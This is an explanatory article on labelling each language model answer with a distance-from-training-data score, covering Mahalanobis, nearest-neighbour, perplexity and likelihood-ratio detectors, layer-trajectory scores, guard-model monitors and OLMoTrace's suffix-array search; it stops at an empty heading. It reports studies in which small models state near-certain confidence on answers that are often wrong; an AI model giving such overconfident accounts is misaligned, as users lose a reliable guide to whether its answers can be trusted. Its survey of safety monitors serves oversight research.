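# Showing how far each language model answer lies from the training data: live scoring, changing context and batch alternatives

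## What would a distance score on each answer report?

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text, using patterns it learned from an enormous collection of writing. That collection covers some subjects in depth and others hardly at all, and a fluent answer looks much the same in either case. A distance score is a number meant to rise as an input becomes less like a chosen sample of text, called the reference set. Researchers call an input in-distribution when it resembles the reference set and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it doesn't. The proposal is to show such a score, or a label based on it, next to every answer.

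One concrete version came from an aerospace engineer who writes online as Jadair and has developed high-reliability systems for human spaceflight. Jadair's risk-informed framework for using AI in critical applications, published at the end of 2025, borrows the practice of anchoring, in which engineers check a model against physical tests and record the range over which the two agree. Jadair's example is an aerodynamic model that matches wind tunnel data to within 5% between Mach 0.7 and Mach 0.85, at angles of attack from −5° to +10°. Engineers trust results inside those bounds and treat results outside them as extrapolation. Language models come with no such bounds, and Jadair wanted labels to supply them.

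The framework has three labels, each with a confidence figure, by which Jadair means the probability that the answer is correct. Training density is how much material on the topic the training data contained, and its figure runs from 95% for a well-covered topic to 33% for a sparse one. Coverage describes whether the question falls between known cases (interpolation) or beyond them (extrapolation), and how close the nearest known case is. Its figure runs from 95% to 25%. Stability measures how much the answer changes when someone rephrases the question or runs the model repeatedly with random parts switched off, and its figure runs from 95% to 50%. Jadair multiplied the three figures and worked through two queries.

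| | Do these symptoms mean Lyme disease? | Minimum wire gauge for a 20-amp circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| Training density | High, 95% | High, 95% |
| Coverage | Poor, 25% | Good, 95% |
| Stability | Low, 50% | High, 95% |
| Product | 12% | 86% |

Medical writing about Lyme disease is abundant, but diagnosing one person from their symptoms takes extrapolation, because the same symptoms fit several conditions. The wiring question takes less, since electrical codes state the rule directly. Jadair then considered each result together with the consequences of a mistake. These are serious in both cases, but the diagnosis takes more extrapolation, so it was rated high risk and the wiring medium risk.

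Jadair offered the percentages as illustrations, with no measurement behind them, and acknowledged that multiplying them treats the three labels as independent. The product is the probability that all three conditions hold only if none of them affects the odds of the others. They probably do affect each other, because thin training data is a likely cause of unstable answers, so a sparse topic would be penalized twice for the same lack of data. Three conditions that each hold 95% of the time can all hold together between 85% and 95% of the time, depending on how they overlap. For the Lyme figures, the range is 0% to 25%. Even the right joint probability would not be the probability of a correct answer, because a model can extrapolate and be right.

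In the strict sense, a point interpolates a dataset when it lies inside the dataset's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every data point. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that this almost never happens in data with more than about 100 dimensions. With 1,000 reference points and 4,096 independent coordinates, a plausible width for a language model's internal representation, a new point from the same source has roughly a 99.8% chance of falling between the smallest and largest reference values on any one coordinate. Its chance of doing so on all 4,096 is only about 0.03%, and the hull is smaller than the box formed by those ranges. Real coordinates are correlated, which softens the effect, but a label based on the strict definition would still mark practically every answer as "extrapolation",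 including the wire-gauge one, so a usable label has to report a degree of distance.

Density and coverage describe where a question lies relative to some body of text, which is what a distance score measures. Stability describes how the answers behave, and it can mislead. Jadair's later experiment with repeated questions, *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, found answers that were consistently wrong and therefore looked stable. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) counts such cases for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it left to right. Repeated runs settled firmly on a wrong answer for 78 questions, 4.9% of the sample, and in nearly all of those cases all 20 runs agreed.

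### What the model computes between question and answer

Before a model processes any text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK" split as D/EEP/SEE/K, which helps explain why a model might miscount its letters. The model then passes the tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, which depends on that token and the ones before it. The hidden state for "gauge" therefore differs between a question about wiring and one about railways.

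An embedding is a single list of numbers that stands for a whole text. It can come from the model's own hidden states or from a separate, smaller model built for the purpose. Texts with similar meanings should get similar embeddings, so the distance between two embeddings can measure how different the texts are.

*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes two phases of answering. In the prefill phase, the model processes the prompt and produces the first token of its answer. In the decode phase, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, feeding each back in to produce the next. During prefill, the model computes the hidden states of all the prompt tokens in parallel (*APT-LLM*, 2025), so a score for the question alone can be ready before the user sees any of the answer. A score that also covers the answer must be either calculated once the answer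 is complete or updated as the tokens arrive.

Training also has stages: in pretraining, a model learns to predict general text, and in post-training, developers use examples and feedback to shape how it behaves. Together these texts make up the training distribution. Most companies disclose little about their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI published all of it for its open Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on selected material such as mathematics and code, and a further stage on long documents. Post-training then used example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good outputs. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training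 data at 45 billion tokens, so the pretraining data is about 130 times larger. The line between pretraining and post-training is blurred because the Olmo developers deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data.

### Far from which texts?

In the research literature, "far from the training data" can mean far from any one of at least four different bodies of text.

The pretraining data is the most literal choice. *LMD3* (Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues, 2024) measured training density, meaning how much training text lies close to a given input in an embedding space. For one 6.9-billion-parameter model, it used the actual pretraining corpus, cut into about 3.5 billion sequences. A text was counted as in-distribution only if it came directly from that corpus, so a question from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, is out-of-distribution even if its subject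 is ordinary.

The same input can be close to the pretraining data but far from the post-training data. Raw server logs, for example, may resemble a lot of pretraining text but almost nothing in a set of question-and-answer examples. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) searched the two kinds of data separately because they differ in format and purpose.

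Other researchers compare against a curated sample of normal use. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) assembled about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public collections (Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant) and treated distance from them as a warning sign. These prompts represent acceptable requests, but the model answering them may never have trained on any of them.

The last is the training set of a separate safety classifier, or guard model, which sorts conversations into safe and unsafe. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models on about 85,000 conversations, deliberately leaving out several kinds of bad behaviour. They then measured how far new conversations lay from the safe part of that set.

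Feng and colleagues' Swahili test shows how much two of these readings can differ. They machine-translated harmless conversations of the familiar kind into Swahili and scored each with a guard model combined with Mahalanobis distance, which is distance from the centre of a reference set, scaled by how much the set varies in each direction. They had set the detector to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, but it flagged 98.4% of the Swahili ones. The guard model alone flagged none. Feng and colleagues say their test conversations are not out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to the underlying models' pretraining data. A label reading "far from the training data" would therefore have been accurate about the classifier's 85,000 conversations but wrong about the pretraining corpus. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference set reduced the false alarm rate to 7.6%, which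 would have removed the label from most of the answers.

### How researchers grade a score

AUROC, one of two statistics common in this field, is the chance that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. Suppose four in-distribution inputs get distance scores of 10, 20, 30 and 60, and three OOD inputs get 40, 50 and 70. The OOD input scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and random guessing averages 0.5. Below 0.5, OOD inputs tend to score lower than in-distribution ones.

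Assigning a label requires a cut-off, although calculating AUROC does not. A cut-off of 35 flags all three OOD inputs, but also the in-distribution input that scored 60. The false positive rate, the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged, is then one in four. Raising the cut-off to 65 reduces that rate to zero but misses two of the three OOD inputs.

Published figures depend on which error rate the researchers fix in advance. Feng and colleagues fix the false positive rate at 1% and report how many unsafe conversations they catch. Ganguly and colleagues instead require the detector to catch 95% of harmful prompts and report how many safe ones it flags by mistake. On OffensEval, a hate speech benchmark, their detector wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, against 75.2% for the best competing method, with the 40,000 harmless prompts as the reference set.

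Even a small false positive rate can make most warnings in a live product false. If 1,000 of a million answers respond to OOD inputs, a detector that catches 95% of those 1,000 with a 1% false positive rate raises 950 correct warnings and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than one warning in eleven is correct.

### Distance, confidence, correctness and harm

A user who sees "far from the training data" will probably take it to mean "likely to be wrong". That inference needs evidence, because distance differs from the properties people usually care about.

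Confidence is the measure most easily confused with distance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference with image classifiers. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs can label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane has the features that separate the two animals. The paper also shows a problem with distance itself. When a classifier was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested on dogs, Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required the features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped in the classifier's internal representation. A low distance can therefore mean either that the input is familiar or that the representation leaves out the features that make it unfamiliar.

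Language models can also state their confidence in words, but those statements often do little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple offers app developers. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8%. The AUROC, here the chance that a correct answer carries higher stated confidence than a wrong one, was 0.47. Three comparable small models scored between 0.47 and 0.52. Agreement among five repeated answers was a better guide, with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) likewise found no clear difference between models' confidence in their right and wrong answers.

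Xia and colleagues searched the training data for the origin of these confidence statements. For each answer, they retrieved ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence figure. They then estimated which texts had more influence on the figure the model gave. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the texts about confidence more often had the greater influence; in the 7-billion-parameter version, the texts on the topic did. So a stated "95%" may come more from general text about certainty than from anything the model learned about the subject. A distance score at least measures a property of the input, though it's not yet clear what that score predicts.

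Answers near the training data can be wrong, and distant ones can be right. Kalai and colleagues proved that a pretrained model will make errors even if its training data contains none. Their clearest case is arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which can't be inferred from patterns in other data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model (one that has had no post-training) should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This bound assumes that the model is roughly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies, which pretraining tends to produce. A question about an obscure person's birthday resembles thousands of others, so a score based on text similarity would probably rate it as near. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text, and in those cases the input may be very near that text.

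Kalai and colleagues also list unfamiliar prompts as a cause of error, such as the question of which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead. A distance score is most likely to help with these errors, but a model can also answer an unfamiliar question correctly. For example, it can add two long numbers correctly even if no document contains that sum.

Distance from the training data is also separate from harm. Feng and colleagues explain that a guard model checks whether a conversation is safe, while an OOD detector checks whether it resembles anything seen before. The Swahili conversations, for example, were unfamiliar but harmless. Ganguly and colleagues argue that attacks on a model have to depart from typical language, which would make distance a fair proxy for danger. That depends largely on their reference set, which contains only harmless prompts. An ordinary insult would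 look familiar if the reference were pretraining data, which includes plenty of abusive writing from the web.

### Fixed tests and live conversations

In static analysis, researchers score isolated inputs offline with a fixed model and a fixed reference set. In actual use, the context is dynamic because earlier turns, retrieved documents, tool results and instructions change what the model processes.

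The experiments on distance described above are static, but a label on each answer would have to work as the context changes. The wire-gauge question is short and familiar on its own. If the user asks it after pasting in a forty-page inspection report, its hidden states also depend on the report, so a score computed from them can change even though the question is the same. An alarm level that flags 1% of isolated questions may flag a very different share of questions that arrive with documents attached. The developer of a live label therefore has to decide whether the score covers the latest message, the whole conversation or the answer, and calibrate it on inputs of that kind.

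## How is distance measured inside the model?

While a model answers, it computes hidden states for every token and a probability for every token it might write next. Researchers have built distance scores from both. The most common is Mahalanobis distance, which Feng and colleagues used in their Swahili test.

### Mahalanobis distance

To set up the score, a developer runs the model on every text in a reference set and saves the hidden states from one layer. Averaging these over the tokens gives a single list of numbers, or vector, for each text. Two statistics then summarize the reference set. The mean, μ, marks its centre. The covariance matrix, Σ, records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. A new input goes through the same layer and the same averaging to give a vector z, and its distance is

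$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

The inverse matrix in the middle divides each deviation from the centre by the usual variation in that direction. Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates, which vary independently around a mean of (0, 0) with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The point (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the centre, so its distance is 1. The point (0, 1.5) is closer to the centre in ordinary distance, but it is three standard deviations away, so its distance is 3. *ReMaD* (2026) explains that ordinary distance treats a cluster as round, whereas Mahalanobis distance can also fit a stretched one.

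The score requires access to hidden states, which companies that sell a model through an online interface usually don't share. It also assumes that the reference vectors form a single Gaussian cloud, densest at the centre and thinning out in every direction. The reference texts must outnumber the coordinates for the matrix to have an inverse, unless the developer adjusts the matrix, for example by adding a small constant along its diagonal.

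A raw Mahalanobis distance would mean little to a user. The average squared distance across the reference set always equals the number of coordinates, so if hidden states have 4,096 numbers, a typical reference text has a squared distance of around 4,096. For a label, the distance would have to be converted into something readable, such as the percentage of reference texts that lie closer to the centre.

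The result also depends on which layer is used and how tokens are combined. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which collects uncertainty scores for language models, suggests averaging the last layer's hidden states over the generated tokens. Other researchers have had better results from middle layers. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found that in vision models, how well the Mahalanobis score works depends strongly on the representation. Averaging can cancel out unusual tokens, so *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) replaces the plain average with learned weights.

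### Subtracting a background

Some directions vary a lot in any kind of text, and a large deviation along them says little about whether an input belongs to a particular reference set. Relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by fitting a second mean and covariance to a broad background set, such as a sample of web pages, and subtracting one squared distance from the other:

$$R(z)=D^2_{\text{reference}}(z)-D^2_{\text{background}}(z)$$

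In the two-coordinate example, suppose the background has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2 in both directions. The point (2, 0) has a squared distance of 1 from each set, so its relative score is 0. The point (0, 1.5) has a squared distance of 9 from the reference set and about 0.56 from the background, so its relative score is about 8.4. Horizontal deviations cancel because the two sets vary equally in that direction. The vertical deviation remains because it is ordinary for text in general but unusual for the reference set.

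The subtraction can give an unremarkable score to an input unlike any normal text, which would be a serious fault in a label meant to warn of unfamiliar material. The point (10, 0), for example, is five standard deviations from both centres, but its relative score is also 0. A relative score shows only whether the input resembles the reference set more than it resembles text at large.

Ren, Luo and colleagues at Google (2022) applied these distances to text generation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. Their models had an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. They computed an input score from the average of the encoder's final hidden states and an output score from the average of the decoder's.

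Ren and colleagues used a summarization model that had been fine-tuned (trained further for one task) on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with very short summaries. They took 10,000 of those training examples as the reference set and 10,000 documents from C4, a large web crawl, as the background. For the output score, the reference vectors came from the human-written BBC summaries, and the background vectors came from the model's summaries of the web documents. The table gives the AUROC for telling four other kinds of text from BBC articles.

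| | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Casual chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, Mahalanobis | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Input, relative | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Output, Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Output, relative | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

All four scores separated Reddit stories and chats from BBC news almost perfectly. News from other publishers was harder to separate, and there the background correction helped the input score most. For CNN and Daily Mail, the output distinguished them from BBC news far better than the input did. The articles were fairly similar to BBC ones, but Ren and colleagues noticed that the model often summarized those from CNN as "All images are copyrighted", which looks nothing like a BBC summary.

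Their translation experiment used 100,000 English–French sentence pairs from the model's training data as the reference set. The relative input score distinguished Koran and IT passages from in-domain text with AUROCs of about 0.96. On legal text its AUROC was 0.389, so the ranking was reversed. Legal text shared more of its vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did, and the model translated it better than held-out sentences from its own training source. The score was therefore arguably correct, and legal text should not have been assumed to be OOD.

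A developer who has both the reference and background sets can also train a simple classifier to tell them apart. Ren and colleagues showed that relative Mahalanobis distance reduces to this kind of classifier when the two sets have the same covariance. Their classifier reached 0.997 on CNN and Daily Mail inputs, well above the relative distance. But it gave other news and casual chats largely overlapping scores. The relative distance placed other news between BBC articles and chats, and a label that reports how far away an input is has to show such gradations.

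### Anthropic's test on odd requests

In the same year, the AI company Anthropic tried using activation distance to reject unsuitable requests. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally, including its hidden states. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the experiment. The reference set was made up of prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which people ask an assistant for ordinary help. Anthropic tested whether prompts from a separate harmlessness dataset, which the detector had never seen, would lie further away.

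An earlier version of relative Mahalanobis distance relied on reference data sorted into meaningful classes. The helpfulness prompts had no such classes, so the researchers changed the formula. They computed the squared Mahalanobis distance with the full covariance matrix, then subtracted a version that used only each coordinate's own variance, ignoring how coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) fits this pattern and scores about 1.05 − 2 = −0.95. The point (1, −1) is equally far from the centre in ordinary distance but breaks the pattern, and it scores 20 − 2 = 18. The modified score is therefore high for unusual combinations of features and mostly unaffected by features that are merely extreme.

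For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters and 64 layers, the best AUROC was about 0.85, using the middle layers. Showing the filter ten harmful prompts raised it to 0.94. With the same help, a model 4,000 times smaller, with 13 million parameters, reached 0.86, about the same as the largest model without the prompts. The paper presents the filter as an experiment; its main method for making the assistant harmless was training on human feedback. The researchers saw the filter's generality as its advantage, since it could catch any request unlike the helpful ones, and its weaker detection of harmful requests in particular as its drawback.

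### When one cloud doesn't fit

A single mean and covariance describe a uniform collection such as BBC articles reasonably well, but they describe varied text much less well. Suppose half the reference texts are computer code, clustered around −3 on some coordinate, and half are letters, clustered around +3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each cluster. The overall mean is 0 and the overall standard deviation is about 3.04. A typical letter then has a distance of about 1, while an input at 0 has a distance of 0 and so counts as the most familiar, even though there are no reference texts there.

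*RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) reports this problem in translation models. Each model translated one language into English and was tested on related languages and on other subjects. A Spanish-to-English model returned the Catalan for "That'll put you in danger" unchanged, and it translated the Catalan for "This is a fish" as a long string of the letter "a". When the encoder's hidden states were projected onto two dimensions, familiar and unfamiliar sentences each formed several separate clusters, contrary to the assumption behind Mahalanobis distance. Measured against sentences from the model's usual source, Mahalanobis distance detected a change of language with an AUROC of 0.92, but a change of subject, to medical or parliamentary text, with an AUROC of only 0.78.

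Labelled categories can solve the problem. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) studies dialogue systems that sort each request into one of a fixed list of intents. The method computes a separate mean for each intent, with one shared covariance, and scores a new request by its distance to the nearest mean. On a dataset with 150 intents and 15,000 reference requests, the AUROC was 0.984. Fine-tuning the classifier had pulled each intent's requests into a tight cluster well away from the others, so the Gaussian assumption became roughly true. The system still wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message" because it is close in meaning to one of the listed intents, sending text messages.

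General text has no such list of categories. Darrin and colleagues point out that text generation would need a separate fit for each token or for some unknown kind of class. A developer could sort the reference texts into clusters automatically, but the score would then depend on how many clusters the developer chose.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids the assumption of any particular shape. The developer stores every reference vector, scales all vectors to length 1, and measures the distance from a new input to the k-th closest one:

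$$N_k(z)=\left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}-\frac{r_{(k)}}{\lVert r_{(k)}\rVert}\right\rVert$$

Here r₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest reference vector. An input in the gap between the code and the letters would now get a high score, because its neighbours are all far away. With k = 1,000, an input on a subject that fewer than 1,000 reference texts cover will look distant even if several of them match it almost exactly. A small k avoids this, but then a few stray texts in the reference set can make a strange input look familiar. Kernel density estimates are a similar but smoother measure, in which every reference text contributes according to how close it is.

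Ren and colleagues tried k = 1,000 on their summarization task. The input score reached 0.887 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, better than either Mahalanobis score, but it did worse than both on the other four test sets. Hofmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same model and kind of reference data, and got only 0.543 on CNN and Daily Mail. Their Mahalanobis distance result was much closer to Ren and colleagues' (0.690 versus 0.651). The nearest-neighbour score seems to depend more on its settings, which a developer would have trouble choosing without OOD examples to test on.

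### Scores from token probabilities

Perplexity needs no hidden states and no stored reference vectors. It measures how badly the model predicts a text, using only the probability that the model gave to each token:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\right)$$

T is the number of tokens, and each probability depends on the input x and the tokens before it. If a three-token text has probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens at each step. A developer can calculate perplexity for the user's question or for the model's own answer. Perplexity works as a distance score only if the model predicts unfamiliar text badly. The implicit reference set is everything the model was trained on, though the most recent training probably counts for more.

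That assumption often fails. In Ren and colleagues' test, using the perplexity of the model's summaries to tell CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles gave an AUROC of 0.424, which is worse than chance. The model was slightly more certain of its summaries of the unfamiliar CNN and Daily Mail articles. A stock phrase such as "All images are copyrighted" is a poor summary, but it is easy to predict once it has begun.

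Perplexity did contain information that distance lacked. Ren and colleagues had people rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets, then compared the ratings with perplexity and distance using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Among BBC articles alone, low perplexity went with higher ratings (0.256), while the relative output distance had almost no correlation with them (0.053). Across all four datasets together, distance correlated more strongly with the ratings than perplexity did (0.385 against 0.300), and the sum of the two rankings correlated more strongly than either (0.415). Distance mostly identified which kinds of text the model handles badly, and perplexity helped pick out weak answers within a familiar kind.

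A likelihood ratio corrects plain probability in much the same way as a background set corrects Mahalanobis distance. It compares a fine-tuned model with the base model from which it came:

$$L(x)=\log p_{\text{base}}(x)-\log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)$$

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on legal documents. A contract gets a log-probability of −120 from the base model and −100 from the fine-tuned one, so its score is −20. A short recipe gets −80 and −85, so its score is +5. The fine-tuned model's probability alone would make the recipe look more familiar than the contract, mainly because the recipe has fewer tokens. The ratio correctly ranks the contract as closer to the training data because fine-tuning made the contract more probable and the recipe less so.

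Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, tested the idea on Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. When the reference set was newsgroup posts and the OOD texts were single sentences from film reviews, the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000, while plain likelihood had 0.008, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. Plain likelihood ranked the texts backwards because the newsgroup posts were much longer, and every extra token lowers a text's total probability.

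The method needs a second model of comparable size, and the reference set is whatever data the fine-tuning added. For a chat assistant, that would be the post-training data, so the ratio couldn't show that a subject is rare in pretraining. The method also assumes that OOD inputs are normal language that the base model handles well. Text-message spam breaks this assumption because it contains deliberate misspellings. With ordinary messages as the reference set, the ratio for the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.866, below the 0.960 of plain likelihood. As with the point (10, 0), when an input is unusual for both models, subtracting one model's score from the other's hides how unusual it is.

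Short questions were a different problem because they contain too few words to reveal much, so Zhang and colleagues had the fine-tuned model answer first and then scored the answer. When they asked a model fine-tuned on mathematics whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it calculated that 30 of 50 states is 60% and answered "30". With mathematics problems as the reference and general yes/no questions as the OOD set, the ratio for the question alone scored 0.130, while the ratio for the answer given the question scored 0.751. For a model fine-tuned on law, however, the answer given the question scored 0.131 on the same yes/no questions, and the answer alone scored 0.888. A developer would therefore have to find the right variant for each model.

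At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Most scores use only one of these probabilities, but Darrin and colleagues' Rainproof detector uses all of them. One version measures how much the probabilities at each step differ from those in which all tokens are equally likely, then averages the result over the answer. It needs no reference set, and it detected changes of subject with an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.78 for Mahalanobis distance. The other version averages each token's probability over the whole answer and finds the most similar set of averages among stored reference answers, which makes it a nearest-neighbour score on probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.86.

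Darrin and colleagues also tested BLOOMZ, a multilingual model that is closer to a general assistant. Its developers did not deliberately include German in its training, so German sentences should be far from its training data. The researchers asked it to translate sentences into English and tried to pick out the German ones, using languages it had been trained on as the reference. The best Rainproof score reached 0.71 and Mahalanobis distance reached 0.66, while the scores without a reference set ranged from 0.50 to 0.59. All of these are well below the results for the same kinds of score on specialized translation models.

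A detector can also remove unfamiliar inputs without improving the output. Darrin and colleagues set each detector to discard 20% of familiar sentences and scored the remaining translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. When the subject changed, Mahalanobis distance discarded 63% of the unfamiliar sentences, yet the average BLEU fell slightly, from 46.2 to 45.4. Plain likelihood discarded only 24% of them but raised the average to 50.9. Removing unfamiliar sentences gained little because the models translated most of the unfamiliar subjects nearly as well as the familiar ones.

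### Following the computation across layers and tokens

All the hidden-state scores so far use a single layer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that single-layer scores fail for mathematics because unrelated problems can have the same answer. Both 1 + 3 and the integral of x from 1 to 3 equal 4, so the output vectors for the two problems are close together. On average, the answers in each of their mathematics datasets used only 0.18% of the model's vocabulary, compared with more than 6% for translations and summaries. Embeddings of the questions are little better at distinguishing types of problem. In one small test with a separate embedding model, "2+3+4=?" was more similar to an expression with powers of x and y than to "8-0+9=?".

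Their TV Score (for "trajectory volatility") measures how much the distance changes on the way through the model. It computes the squared Mahalanobis distance at every layer, each with its own mean and covariance, and averages the size of the change from one layer to the next:

$$TV=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left|D_l^2-D_{l-1}^2\right|$$

L is the number of steps between layers. Suppose one input has squared distances of 10, 12, 11 and 13 over four layers, and another has 10, 30, 12 and 13. Both end at 13, so a final-layer score would be the same for both. The changes between layers are 2, 1 and 2 for the first input, which gives a TV Score of 1.7, and 20, 18 and 1 for the second, which gives a score of 13. Wang and colleagues observed that the hidden states changed less in the last layers for familiar problems, as if the answer were nearly settled, but kept changing for unfamiliar ones.

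The TV Score was tested on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on 360 arithmetic word problems, which also served as the reference set. It separated arithmetic word problems from harder mathematics, such as algebra and geometry, with an AUROC of 0.988, compared with 0.856 for perplexity and 0.749 for Mahalanobis distance on the output. When the comparison was with other collections of word problems, the TV Score's AUROC was 0.926 and the output distance's fell to 0.445. These are large gains, but 360 problems are far too few to estimate a covariance over thousands of coordinates without adjustment, and the reference set covers a very narrow kind of question.

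The advantage may not carry over to other inputs. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) adapted the TV Score to input tokens and tested it on four tasks, using 200 to 250 normal messages from each as the reference set. After Saghir matched the normal and abnormal texts for length, the AUROC was 0.805 for spam, 0.533 for attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, and below 0.5 for toxic and hateful messages. The model was much smaller and the task was different, so these results don't contradict those on mathematics, but they suggest that movement between layers is not a general sign of unfamiliarity.

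*D²HScore* (2025) also follows hidden states through the model, but it needs no reference set. It combines how widely the token vectors spread within a layer with how much the vectors of the most important tokens change between layers. It is meant to detect hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), so it measures a property of the answer rather than its distance from any body of text.

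Other methods also use Mahalanobis distance but don't average the hidden states first. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) computes a distance for each generated token and then averages the distances, so one very unusual token can still raise the score. Because pretraining data is seldom available, its reference set consists of tokens from generated answers, selected by a correctness test. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) fits two reference sets, one from tokens in correct answers and one from tokens in incorrect answers. It then trains a small model to combine the two distances with the language model's own confidence into a new confidence score. These scores more directly address the user's real concern, which is whether the answer is correct, but they require graded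 answers, and a label based on them would no longer show distance from the training data.

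## Can each answer be compared with the training data itself?

Mahalanobis distance and similar scores compare an input with a sample of texts, usually a few hundred to a hundred thousand. A developer who has all of a model's training data can instead compare each answer with that data directly, by searching it for the answer's words.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) offers such a search, called OLMoTrace, to people who use its open models. It highlights the parts of an answer that also occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMOTRACE*). For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat model, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, which include the pretraining, midtraining and post-training data.

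### Finding a phrase among trillions of tokens

Reading 4.6 trillion tokens from start to finish for every answer would take far too long. OLMoTrace uses infini-gram, a search engine that sorts the corpus in advance into a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the corpus, in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Suppose the whole corpus is "the brown wire is live the blue wire is neutral". Its ten positions sort like this:

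| Row | Position | Text from that position onward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | blue wire is neutral |
| 2 | 2 | brown wire is live the blue wire is neutral |
| 3 | 4 | is live the blue wire is neutral |
| 4 | 9 | is neutral |
| 5 | 5 | live the blue wire is neutral |
| 6 | 10 | neutral |
| 7 | 6 | the blue wire is neutral |
| 8 | 1 | the brown wire is live the blue wire is neutral |
| 9 | 3 | wire is live the blue wire is neutral |
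| 10 | 8 | wire is neutral |

The suffix array is the middle column. All occurrences of a phrase are in neighbouring rows, as "wire is" does in rows 9 and 10, so the computer can count them by finding the first and last rows. To find them, it checks the middle row, works out whether the phrase belongs above or below, discards the other half, and repeats. Ten rows take at most four checks, and trillions take about 40.

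Now suppose a model answers "the brown wire is neutral", which is false and dangerous. The computer needs to find the longest run of words, starting with the first, that also occurs in the corpus. It can do this with one search for the whole sentence, instead of looking up "the", then "the brown", and so on until a search fails. The search finds where the sentence would belong, between rows 8 and 9. Row 8 begins with the same four words, and row 9 shares no opening words with the sentence. No other row can match more than row 8 does, because a text with a longer matching opening would sort even closer to the sentence. The longest match is therefore "the brown wire is".

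Searching in the same way from each of the other words gives "brown wire is", "wire is neutral", "is neutral" and "neutral". The computer then drops every match that lies inside a longer one, which leaves "the brown wire is" and "wire is neutral". An answer of 458 tokens contains 105,111 spans, but this method needs only 458 searches to find the longest matches, and they can all run at the same time. A second search then lists where each match occurs, mostly reusing data that the first search has just read.

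### From matches to documents

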